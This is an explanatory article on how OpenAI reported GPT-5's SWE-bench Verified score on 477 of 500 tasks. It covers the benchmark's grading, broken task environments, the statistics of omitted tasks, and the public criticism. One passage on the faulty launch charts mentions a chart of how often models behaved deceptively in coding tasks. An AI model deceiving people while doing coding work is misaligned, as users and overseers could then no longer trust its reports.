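# OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of 500 tasks

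## How SWE-bench Verified works and why some tasks fail to run

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks that AI developers use to compare how well their models write code. When it launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and called it state of the art. OpenAI had computed that score on 477 of the tasks, leaving out 23 that it said did not run reliably on its systems. Critics objected that the score was not quite comparable with those of Anthropic, a rival laboratory that was by then reporting results on all 500.

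### From bug report to score

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss the code of open-source projects. A user who finds a fault posts an "issue" describing it. A programmer with a fix offers it in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge into the code if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used these issues and pull requests to build *SWE-bench*, a test for language models. They started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, including the 500 later used in SWE-bench Verified.

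Many of the tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, gives an example from sympy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could fix the issue in under 15 minutes, and the accepted fix changed five lines. The issue text also suggested a solution, which differed slightly from the one the maintainers merged.

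OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes another sympy task as an example. A user reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The model receives the text of this issue and a copy of sympy's code from just before the fix. It works through a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts and tools and runs its steps, so it can search the files, reproduce the crash and edit the code that seems to be at fault. Its answer is a patch, a set of changes to the code.

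The model has no access to the tests used to grade its patch. The grading software sets up a container (an isolated environment holding the project and the other software it needs), applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and must now pass. For this task, it includes a check that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`. The second group passed both before and after the human fix and must still pass, which catches a patch that fixes the crash but breaks something else. The task counts as solved only if every required test passes. A model's score is the percentage of attempted tasks that it solves, so on the full set each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

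### The choice of the 500 tasks

OpenAI wanted a test of this kind for its Preparedness Framework, which tracks dangerous abilities in its models, including the ability to do software work unaided. It concluded that the original SWE-bench understated what models could do. Some issues were too vague to act on, some hidden tests rejected correct fixes, and some tasks were so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the model wrote. OpenAI and the SWE-bench authors released the Verified subset in August 2024 to address these faults.

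OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 randomly drawn tasks. Three annotators independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings for each criterion and removed any task that scored 2 or 3 on either, or that an annotator flagged for another major problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks and left roughly 540. From those, OpenAI took as many as it could of the tasks that annotators expected to need more than an hour, then chose the rest of the 500 at random.

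The two ratings cover the wording of the issue and the fairness of the tests, but not whether the task will run on someone else's machines. According to *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024), a benchmark built from the same 500 tasks, the screening did remove some tasks where the environment, rather than the solution, made tests fail. That benchmark still excludes 7 of the 500 because attempts to recreate their environment failed.

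The remaining tasks are mostly easy. Brand and Denain report that annotators estimated 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. The accepted fixes average 5 changed lines in the quickest group and 14 in the next. Nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The time estimates may be optimistic. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks is a very small sample.

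When SWE-bench Verified was released, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best scaffold OpenAI tried. On 1 September 2026, the top score in the *SWE-bench Verified* ranking by Vals AI, a company that tests models, was 97%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. OpenAI has also stopped using it, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives flawed tests and contamination (the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data) as the reasons.

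### Why even the reference solution can fail

Every task needs a test environment, which is the container where the model works and the tests run, including its software versions and network settings. It has to resemble a programmer's computer at the time of the original fix, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. If the environment is wrong, tests fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. An evaluator can look for such tasks by grading the reference solution, which is the human-written fix that the project accepted. The SWE-bench software has a built-in option for this. If the reference solution fails, a model's failure on the same task is not evidence about the model's ability.

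The SWE-bench team at first assumed that conda, a tool that installs a chosen set of packages, would be enough to make results repeatable. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) calls that setup "underspecified" in hindsight, since results still varied with the platform and each user's configuration. Working with OpenAI, the team gave every task its own Docker image, a stored template from which a container starts. The reference solution then passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 original tasks. *SWT-Bench* (2024), another benchmark built on those tasks, had to discard 311 of them because the reference solution did not pass cleanly. The paper mentions Django tests that occasionally received a server error, slow sympy tests that timed out, and a test tool that did not allow calls to outside programs. Both projects used the same tasks and fixes, so most of the gap between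 5 and 311 presumably comes from how each team ran them.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents Epoch's own runs, lists two typical causes of failure: tests that need network access, and project versions that are incompatible with the other software specified for the task.

Epoch AI, among others, cuts the container off from the network because a model with an internet connection could look up the fix that the project merged years ago. But some projects' own tests go online, such as those of requests, a Python library for sending and fetching data over the web. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, identified nine tasks with such tests among the 500, most of them from requests and the documentation tool Sphinx. The tests send files to a public test site, for instance, or check whether live web links still work. Models solved all nine tasks in runs with a network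 connection, but every offline attempt timed out.

SWE-bench environments become harder to reproduce over time because the official build instructions mostly do not fix exact package versions, as Epoch AI pointed out when it published ready-made images for the benchmark. One Django task, for example, asks for asgiref 3.3.2 or later, so two evaluators who follow the same instructions a year apart can end up with different versions. If a package is no longer available, the build fails. Some tasks are unreliable even when the build succeeds. Epoch AI built images for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 16 did not run reliably.

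In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the environments without containers and printed some of the error logs. In a task from xarray, a library for labelled arrays of data, 1,753 tests passed and one failed, probably because the installed version of a package for physical units stored one of its components under a different name from the one the test expected. There is no partial credit, so a correct fix is marked as a failure if even one required test fails. In a task from the astronomy library astropy, the tests never started because a text-parsing package issued a warning that a function name was out of date, and the test run treated the warning as an error.

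Some tasks fail for reasons other than the two Epoch AI gives. Liu and colleagues set aside eight tasks besides the nine that need a network. In three of them, the recorded test names do not match the names in the test output, and in two the test runner can no longer load the tests. In another two, the reference solution fails its own tests, and one task passes before anyone edits the code. Some tasks also have tests whose results vary between runs on the same patch. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports this problem in 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an earlier selection of 300, and says these tests occasionally rejected even the reference solution. Whether such a task counts as broken depends on how often the evaluator runs it and how many failures the evaluator will accept.

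### Three ways to treat a broken task

An evaluator can repair a broken task, count it as failed, or leave it out.

To repair broken tasks, Yuan and colleagues adjusted installation commands by hand and ran a local copy of the public test site for some of the network tests to connect to. They removed individual tests from the grading of some tasks, and counted nine tasks they could not fix as passed. They estimated that all these special cases changed the score by at most 3 points. In a check on one small model, the same patches scored 13.4% under the official grading and 14.8% under theirs, a difference of seven tasks.

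Counting a broken task as failed takes no extra work and keeps the total at 500, but it penalises the model for a fault in the evaluator's setup. Liu and colleagues rejected this approach because they said it would lower every model's score equally and "add only noise". They left out 17 tasks and used the same 483 for every run. They were fairly strict about which tasks to exclude, and kept one that timed out with and without a network connection because a slow test is a property of the task itself. Their argument is sound for comparisons within one study, but it does not help a reader compare a score on 483 tasks with another study's score on 500.

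Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, two of which do not run on a laboratory's machines, and a model solves four of the other eight.

| Treatment of the two broken tasks | Solved | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Count them as failed | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Repair them; the model solves neither | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Repair them; the model solves one | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Repair them; the model solves both | 6 | 10 | 60% |

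Counting the broken tasks as failed gives the lowest score the model could have received if they had been repaired. Leaving them out gives a score between the lowest and highest possible repaired scores, and it matches the actual repaired score only if the model would have solved the broken tasks at the same rate as the others. Suppose the model solves *s* of *n* working tasks and would solve *r* of *b* broken tasks after repair. The score without the broken tasks is *s*/*n*, and the repaired score is (*s* + *r*)/(*n* + *b*). The score without the broken tasks is higher exactly when *r*/*b* is smaller than *s*/*n*, which means the broken tasks are harder for this model than the rest.

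When one laboratory tests several models on the same machines, leaving out the broken tasks or counting them as failed produces the same ranking, because the ranking depends only on how many working tasks each model solves. The choice can change the ranking when different laboratories test the models. Suppose a second laboratory repairs both broken tasks and tests another model, which solves the same four tasks as the first model and neither of the repaired ones. The two models did equally well on the eight tasks they both attempted, but the second laboratory reports 40% (four of ten), while the first, which left out the two broken tasks, reports 50% (four of eight).

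## What OpenAI disclosed, what critics said and how OpenAI answered

### The subset before GPT-5

OpenAI was using the 477-task subset at least six months before it launched GPT-5. In its *o3-mini System Card*, a safety report of 31 January 2025, OpenAI wrote that all SWE-bench Verified runs "use a fixed subset of n=477 verified tasks" that it had validated on its own infrastructure. "Fixed" means that every model attempted the same tasks. OpenAI did not define "validated", but presumably the reference solutions to these tasks had passed on its machines. The report did not name the omitted tasks or explain what had gone wrong with them.

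OpenAI used the system card to rate how dangerous o3-mini might be, and a strong result on SWE-bench Verified counted towards a higher risk rating. With OpenAI's internal tools, the model solved 61% of the tasks, against 48% for the older o1, and OpenAI cited its performance on the benchmark when it rated o3-mini "Medium" for autonomy. OpenAI had a reason not to inflate the score if it wanted the model to look safe, but a high coding score also helps to sell a model, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives.

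OpenAI gave a much fuller account on 14 April 2025, in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. It reported a score of 54.6%, named all 23 omitted tasks in a footnote, and added that the score would be 52.1% (54.6% × 477/500) if it "conservatively" counted them as failures. The post lists the 54.6% among the highlights at the top but gives the 52.1% only in the small print under a chart.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* repeated the January note word for word. Epoch AI's newsletter attributes the missing tasks in these two models' results to "infrastructure challenges" and uses them as an example of how hard it is to build and maintain test environments. In *Introducing Codex* on 16 May, OpenAI again excluded 23 tasks from its results for codex-1, the model behind its coding agent.

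Anthropic had noticed the difference in task counts by then. When it released two new models on 22 May, it explained in an appendix to *Introducing Claude 4* that their scores are out of the full 500 problems, while "scores for OpenAI models are reported out of a 477 problem subset." The same two sentences appear in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), published on 5 August, two days before GPT-5 came out. That announcement gave Opus 4.1 a score of 74.5% and compared it in a table with other companies' models. Anthropic, too, therefore put 477-task scores beside full-set scores and explained the difference only in an appendix.

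### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a video and several posts on its website. The main post, whose Hong Kong edition is OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), presented 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified as a new state of the art. The Hong Kong edition repeats the January note in English, although the surrounding text is Chinese. The note gives the figure 477 but not the total of 500, so readers who did not know the benchmark's size could not tell how many tasks were missing.

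The post for developers is more explicit. In the caption to the SWE-bench chart, OpenAI wrote that its scores omit 23 of 500 problems, and a footnote to the results table lists them. They are the same 23 as in April, but this time OpenAI did not give a second score that counts them as failures. Near the top of the post, OpenAI called GPT-5 "state-of-the-art (SOTA) across key coding benchmarks" and gave the 74.9% score with no qualification.

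The post's results table includes only OpenAI models, with GPT-5 at 74.9%, GPT-5 mini at 71.0%, o3 at 69.1% and GPT-4.1 at 54.6%. OpenAI used the same 477 tasks for all of them, so leaving out the other 23 does not distort this ranking. "State of the art", however, is a claim about every company's models, and the obvious rival was Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 led it by 0.4 percentage points, or two tasks on the full benchmark.

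OpenAI also disclosed in the chart caption that it gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. It said the same prompt did not help o3, so it had apparently tried the prompt on both models and kept it for the one that benefited. It did not say how many points the prompt added. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 with its own simple scaffold, which had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, changing the scaffold alone can change GPT-5's result on this benchmark by up to 11%. A lead of 0.4 points between two companies' own tests would therefore have meant little even if both had used all 500 tasks.

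Posts and articles about the score repeated few of these qualifications. During the launch video, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5 had reached "a new high on SWE-bench", a post the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. The newsletter article *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* attributed its benchmark results to OpenAI's evaluations, but on SWE-bench it said only that GPT-5, at 74.9%, outperformed Opus 4.1, at 74.5%.

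### The faulty chart

Many people first looked closely at the score because of a drawing error. A bar chart in the launch video listed scores of 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* pointed out that this gave the impression of "total dominance" by GPT-5 when its lead over o3 was small. The printed scores match those in OpenAI's posts, so the mistake was in the bars.

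Another chart in the video, on how often models behaved deceptively in coding tasks, had a wrong number instead. It listed GPT-5 at 50% and o3 at 47.4%, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5%, which fits the bars.

PC Gamer also reported that OpenAI "added a further disclaimer" about the 477 tasks when it corrected the SWE-bench chart. If so, the first people to see the 74.9% score couldn't tell from the chart that tasks were missing, and OpenAI disclosed the omission only after people started complaining about the chart.

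There is little evidence for that order of events. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, shared the faulty chart on launch day and commented that OpenAI had "corrected this already". If the disclaimer arrived with the correction, it would have been only hours late. The image's text description covers the chart's title, bars and legend without mentioning 477 tasks, but such descriptions often omit small print. Alternatively, the note may have been on OpenAI's website from the start, and PC Gamer may have mistaken it for an addition after comparing the website with the video. Later copies of OpenAI's posts include the notes but do not establish when they first appeared.

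The answer matters less because the omission was already public. OpenAI had used the same sentence about 477 tasks in January and April, and Anthropic had pointed out the difference in May and again two days before the launch. But someone who saw only the video would not have known any of this.

### Suspicions of selective omission

On 11 August, an X user whose post PC Gamer quoted compared the two companies' scores and asked, "But where are these 23 missing problems? What are they?" PC Gamer reported that some observers suspected OpenAI of leaving out "a few inconvenient tasks" so that GPT-5 could narrowly beat Opus 4.1. It also said the matter had caught the attention of Elon Musk, who runs the rival AI company xAI, but did not quote him. Also in August, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, criticised OpenAI's use of 477 tasks.

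OpenAI had already answered the question in the post of 11 August when it published the names of the 23 tasks with GPT-4.1. That list is also the best evidence against the strong form of the suspicion, that OpenAI chose the tasks by looking at which ones GPT-5 failed in August. OpenAI named the same 23 tasks in April and was already reporting on a fixed set of 477 in January. Epoch AI calls leaving out tasks that do not run "a fairly common practice" among AI developers.

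This evidence doesn't rule out a milder suspicion. OpenAI may have drawn up the list for honest technical reasons but still have known by August that the 477-task score was the more flattering one. It had reported a more cautious alternative for GPT-4.1 but left one out for GPT-5, when a rival was less than half a point behind. The omission could have been deliberate or an oversight by whoever wrote the caption, and nothing OpenAI published shows which.

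On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a user accused OpenAI of cherry-picking on a different benchmark, τ2-bench, which tests how well models use tools in customer service. The text of OpenAI's developer post featured the telecom version, where GPT-5 scored 96.7%, and left to a table the airline version, where it scored slightly below o3. A user called tedsanders, who claimed to have written that section and made the graphs, replied, "We no doubt highlight the evals that make us look good", but defended the choice of the telecom version because its designers had fixed faults in the grading of the other two. The exchange was not about SWE-bench, but the admission fits the milder suspicion better than the stronger one, since a company can choose which true results to feature without tampering with the tasks.

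### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI responded to the criticism through WIRED, saying that it used a fixed subset of tasks that it had validated on its own infrastructure. It had said much the same in the January note. This answers the charge that OpenAI had picked the tasks to suit GPT-5, but does not address the complaint that a score on 477 tasks is not comparable with one on 500.

The reason OpenAI gave for the omission varied from one announcement to the next:

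| Date in 2025 | Model | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | o3-mini | It kept tasks "validated on our internal infrastructure" |
| 14 April | GPT-4.1 | The omitted problems "could not run on our infrastructure" |
| 16 April | o3 and o4-mini | Same as January |
| 16 May | codex-1 | The omitted tasks were "not runnable on our internal infrastructure" |
| 7 August | GPT-5, main post | Same as January |
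| 7 August | GPT-5, developer post | Solutions "did not reliably pass" (caption); problems "could not run" (footnote) |
| 15 September | GPT-5-Codex | Some tasks "couldn't run in our infrastructure" |

The two wordings in the developer post describe different faults. A task that cannot run gives no result, while a task whose solution does not reliably pass can run, but a correct fix sometimes fails. Excluding tasks of the second kind requires a cutoff for how reliably the solution must pass, and OpenAI did not give one in either of the posts that name the tasks. It also did not say which fault applied to each task.

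The footnote with "could not run" is identical to the one in the GPT-4.1 announcement, including the list of tasks, so OpenAI probably copied it. But OpenAI changed the caption, which said in April that the solutions "could not run" and by August that they "did not reliably pass". Somebody evidently thought about the newer wording, so it is more likely to be accurate. If it is, at least some of the omitted tasks did run on OpenAI's machines, and leaving them out was a matter of judgement.

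On 15 September, less than six weeks after launching GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) said that "historically, including at the time of the GPT‑5 launch", the company had reported results on 477 tasks, and added, "We've since fixed this and now report on all 500 tasks." OpenAI did not describe the fix or mention the critics, so it is unknown whether they prompted the change.

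This statement is consistent with the reply to WIRED, but it gives a different impression of the omission. The word "validated" suggests that the 477 tasks passed a quality check and that the other 23 were faulty. In September, OpenAI described a problem with its own systems that it had been able to fix. Anthropic had been reporting on all 500 tasks since May, which also suggests that the omitted tasks were usable on a suitable setup. None of this shows that the fix was easy or that OpenAI could have made it before the launch.

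GPT-5 scored 72.8% on the full set, below the 74.5% Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.1. OpenAI still gave the older figure, 74.9%, as the earlier state of the art when it explained in 2026 why it had stopped evaluating models on SWE-bench Verified.

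## How much the 23 omitted tasks could change the result

### The range of possible scores

GPT-5's 74.9% on 477 tasks amounts to about 357 solved tasks. Its score on all 500 would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks and about 76.1% if it had solved them all. Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% falls within that range, so including the omitted tasks could have changed which model scored higher.

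GPT-5's reported score of 74.9% could not have come from a single run on 477 tasks, because solving 357 gives 74.8% and solving 358 gives 75.1%. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it averages over four attempts at each task, and an average of 357.3 solved tasks fits the reported score. To beat Opus 4.1 on the full set, GPT-5 would have had to solve at least 16 of the 23 omitted tasks. With 15, it would have scored 74.45%, a tie after rounding.

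The same calculation works for any model and any omission. Let *S* be the score on the tasks that the evaluator kept, *R* the solve rate on the omitted tasks, and *w* the omitted share of the benchmark. The full-set score *F* is the weighted average of the two rates:

*F* = (1 − *w*)*S* + *wR* = *S* − *w*(*S* − *R*)

The subset score is therefore too high by the omitted share times the gap between the two solve rates. For OpenAI's subset, *w* is 23/500, or 4.6%, so even a gap of 10 percentage points changes the score by less than half a point. But GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 was also less than half a point. That lead would have disappeared if GPT-5 had solved 66% of the omitted tasks instead of 75%. Including the omitted tasks could have lowered GPT-5's score by up to 3.4 points but raised it by at most 1.2, because GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks.

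The companies could also have compared their models on the 477 tasks that both attempted. Opus 4.1's full-set score amounts to 372.5 solved tasks, so its score on the 477 would be between 73.3%, if it solved all 23 omitted tasks, and 78.1%, if it solved none. It was ahead of GPT-5 on the shared tasks if it solved 15 or fewer of the 23. The ranking on all 500 tasks depends instead on how many of the 23 GPT-5 would solve.

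### Sampling error

Results on all 500 tasks would still not show which model is better at fixing software, because the tasks are a sample of the many that the benchmark's designers could have chosen, and a different sample would give different scores. The usual estimate of this error for a solve rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 2 percentage points for each of these scores. Averaging several attempts reduces the error a little, but not the part that comes from which tasks are in the set. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 2.8 points, seven times GPT-5's lead.

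Scores also vary when the same model attempts the same tasks again. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a table of results on 50 randomly chosen tasks, includes two runs of Opus 4.1 that scored 54% and 68%, a difference of seven tasks. The variation would be smaller on 500 tasks, but GPT-5's lead was only two tasks.

A paired comparison, which compares the two models' results on each task, would be more precise. Strong models tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels out in the difference between them. Liu and colleagues compared two stages of a model's training this way and called the result "substantially more precise" than subtracting one average from the other.

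A paired comparison depends only on the tasks that exactly one of the two models solves. If GPT-5 alone solves 31 tasks and Opus 4.1 alone solves 29, GPT-5 leads by two tasks, or 0.4 points on the 477. The standard error is roughly √(31 + 29)/477, or 1.6 points, which is smaller than the 2.8 points for an unpaired comparison but still about four times the lead. The error would shrink if the models disagreed on fewer tasks, but a two-task lead would never reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors, because even if GPT-5 solved every task Opus 4.1 did and two more, its lead would be only 1.4 standard errors.

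A paired comparison can include only tasks that both models attempted. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how coding models find relevant code, drops any task that one side never attempted but counts empty answers and software errors as failures. This rule would also have excluded Opus 4.1's results on the 23 tasks. Leaving out tasks would have done little harm if both companies had left out the same ones.

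### GPT-5 against o3

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3 is sounder because both models attempted the same 477 tasks. o3 scored 69.1%, 5.8 points below GPT-5. Even if GPT-5 had failed all 23 omitted tasks and o3 had solved them all, GPT-5 would still have led on the full set, by 71.5% to 70.5%. The 5.8-point lead is about twice the standard error of the difference if the two scores are treated as independent, and a task-by-task comparison would probably show the lead more clearly.

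OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its solutions, which makes the size of its 5.8-point lead over o3 harder to interpret. Some of the lead may come from the prompt and would disappear if neither model received it. OpenAI found that the prompt did not help o3, so giving it to o3 as well would probably not have narrowed the gap.

In the comparison with Claude, the set of tasks, the prompt, the scaffold and the company running the test all differed.

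### The September rerun

On 15 September 2025, OpenAI published scores on all 500 tasks. GPT-5 scored 72.8% and GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation*. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reports the same figures and labels the older model "GPT-5 High". OpenAI had also used high reasoning effort for the launch score of 74.9%, which Neowin mentions without explaining why GPT-5's score fell.

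A score of 72.8% means GPT-5 solved 364 of the 500 tasks. If it again solved about 357 of the original 477, it solved only about 7 of the 23 that OpenAI left out, or about 30%. The omitted tasks would then have been much harder for GPT-5 than the rest, and leaving them out would have raised its score by 2.1 points.

That estimate is weak because it assumes that GPT-5 did exactly as well on the original tasks in September as in August. OpenAI reported only the total, and a small change on the 477 tasks makes a large difference to the result for the other 23:

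| GPT-5's September score on the original 477 tasks | Omitted tasks solved, if the total was 364 |
|---|---|
| 75.9% | 2.0 |
| 74.9% (same as at launch) | 6.7 |
| 73.9% | 11.5 |
| 72.9% | 16.3 |

In the last row, the omitted tasks are barely harder than the others. A drop of a point or two could come from chance, a different prompt or a different scaffold. It could also come from a difference in verbosity, a setting that controls how long the model's answers are. OpenAI measured the launch score at medium verbosity and ran the system card's tests at a higher level, and it warned that changing this setting can change results. The repairs that made the 23 tasks usable may also have affected the test environments of other tasks.

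The 72.8% is still better evidence of GPT-5's full-set score than any estimate from the launch figure, because OpenAI measured it on all 500 tasks. At that score, GPT-5 is 1.7 points behind Opus 4.1, which is less than one standard error of the difference. GPT-5-Codex tied with Opus 4.1.

### Which tasks OpenAI left out

OpenAI's list of omitted tasks gives some clues about why it left them out. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counted how many of the 500 tasks come from each project, so the share OpenAI omitted from each can be calculated.

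| Project | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Omitted by OpenAI | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| pylint | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| matplotlib | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| astropy | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| requests | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| pytest | 19 | 2 | 11% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Django | 231 | 2 | 1% |
| sympy | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| xarray, seaborn and flask | 25 | 0 | 0% |

The 23 omitted tasks don't look like a random selection. If OpenAI had drawn them at random, about 11 would have come from Django, and the chance of getting two or fewer is roughly 1 in 10,000. Matplotlib, a charting library, supplies 7% of the benchmark but nearly a third of the omitted tasks.

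A technical cause would explain the clustering, because tasks from one project use many of the same packages and test tools, so a single incompatible version can break several of them. If tasks had been omitted because GPT-5 failed them, the list would probably be different. GPT-5 failed about a quarter of the tasks it attempted, and nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from Django, so a list of its failures should include many Django tasks unless it almost never failed one.

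The clustering does not rule out that the scores influenced which tasks OpenAI omitted. For example, a company that finds 40 broken tasks might put more effort into repairing the ones its models can solve. All 23 omitted tasks would then have real technical faults, but omitting them would still inflate the models' scores.

Liu and colleagues independently found a fault in six of the 23 tasks. Those six were among the 17 tasks they excluded from their own tests. If lists of 17 and 23 tasks were drawn at random from the 500, they would have only about one task in common on average.

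| Task | Fault found by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| matplotlib-20488 | Its test needs a network connection |
| astropy-7606 | The recorded test names do not match the output |
| astropy-8872 | The test runner can no longer load the tests |
| astropy-8707 | The reference solution fails its own tests |
| django-10097 | The reference solution fails its own tests |
| django-7530 | The tests pass before anyone edits the code |

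The last task, django-7530, has a fault that lets a model pass without doing anything. If OpenAI's setup had the same fault, leaving the task out slightly lowered its models' scores.

Liu and colleagues kept the other 17 tasks on OpenAI's list, so these evidently ran well enough on a different setup a year later. OpenAI kept eight of the nine tasks that Liu and colleagues dropped because their tests connect to the internet, so its grading system presumably had a network connection or some substitute for one. These differences support OpenAI's statement in September that the problem was in its own infrastructure, at least for most of the 23 tasks.

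Other evaluators also had trouble with the three astropy tasks. *Beyond Final Code* (2025), an analysis of errors made by eight coding agents, found that all eight failed these tasks because of bugs in the benchmark. On astropy-7606, every agent passed all the tests, but the grading software marked the task as unsolved. On the other two, the software could not set up or load the tests. The SWE-bench maintainers confirmed all three bugs and had fixed the one in astropy-7606 before the paper was submitted.

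These bugs may have put Opus 4.1 at a disadvantage. Anthropic counted all 500 tasks, and it is unclear whether its setup fixed the three affected tasks. If Opus 4.1 failed them because of the bugs, leaving out just those three would raise its score from 74.5% to 74.9%, the same as GPT-5's.

### How other models do on the omitted tasks

Results from other models could show whether the 23 tasks are unusually hard. Stanford's AIMS lab has released a table showing which of the 500 tasks each of 134 systems solved. Comparing each system's solve rates on the 23 and the 477 would give its value of *R*. This would show whether a model that solves three quarters of the 477 could plausibly solve as few as 29% of the 23, though it would not give GPT-5's value of *R* on OpenAI's machines.

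In 2026, Vals AI reported a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed at most 15, so it solved at least 8 of the 23 that OpenAI omitted. Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of its tests, and it found that at least one run on SWE-bench's own leaderboard had solved 11 of them. Those 16 may not be the same tasks as OpenAI's, but the result shows that a task that fails on one evaluator's machines can be solvable on another's.

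The tasks that OpenAI kept also have faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the issue description in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one pylint task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. With this many faulty tasks, a two-task lead could depend on which model happened to match what the tests required.

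### Independent runs with the same scaffold

Vals AI, an outside evaluator, also tested GPT-5 in August 2025. For its *SWE-bench Benchmark*, it ran 13 models with the same scaffold, SWE-agent, and allowed each up to 150 steps per task. GPT-5 came first with 68.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with 65.0% and xAI's Grok 4 with 58.6%. o3 scored 49.8%. The published summary does not mention Opus 4.1.

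SWE-bench (2025) used mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler scaffold in which the model can only run terminal commands. Its results, published on 8 August, the day after GPT-5's launch, described GPT-5 as on par with Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1, as "still unbeaten". Opus 4.1, then three days old, is not in these results either.

Different models came first in the two tests, partly because the tests covered different models. Vals AI's summary doesn't mention Opus 4 or Opus 4.1. The results differ only slightly for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, the only pair that both sources compare. Vals AI had GPT-5 ahead by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 3, so the two models could be tied.

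Neither test directly checks OpenAI's 74.9%, because OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The SWE-bench authors ran it at medium, as did Vals AI, which used each provider's default settings. Vals AI's results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was better than o3, but Vals AI found a gap of 19 points and OpenAI found 5.8, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the setup.

Princeton HAL's table includes both GPT-5, whose best score was 46%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.1, whose best was 61%. But with only 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, and GPT-5 again ran at medium effort. OpenAI's smaller and older o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5 in the same table, at 54%, which suggests that the setup did not suit GPT-5 or that the sample was too small to rank the models.

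## How other laboratories and evaluators report their scores

### Omissions by Anthropic and Epoch AI

Anthropic also reported scores on a subset, three months before it pointed out that OpenAI did. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it claimed "state-of-the-art performance on SWE-bench Verified" in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* and left the details of the test to an appendix. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* reports that the scores covered the 489 of 500 tasks that were compatible with Anthropic's infrastructure. OpenAI later made the same claim for GPT-5, leaving out about twice as many tasks for a similar reason. Anthropic switched to all 500 tasks in May, four months before OpenAI did.

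Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks and tests every company's models on the same 484, so its scores are comparable with one another. To estimate how much the omission matters, it took GPT-5 mini's score on all 500 tasks from SWE-bench's own leaderboard and recalculated it without the 16. The score went from 59.9% to 59.8%, which means GPT-5 mini solved about 10 of the 16, close to its rate on the rest.

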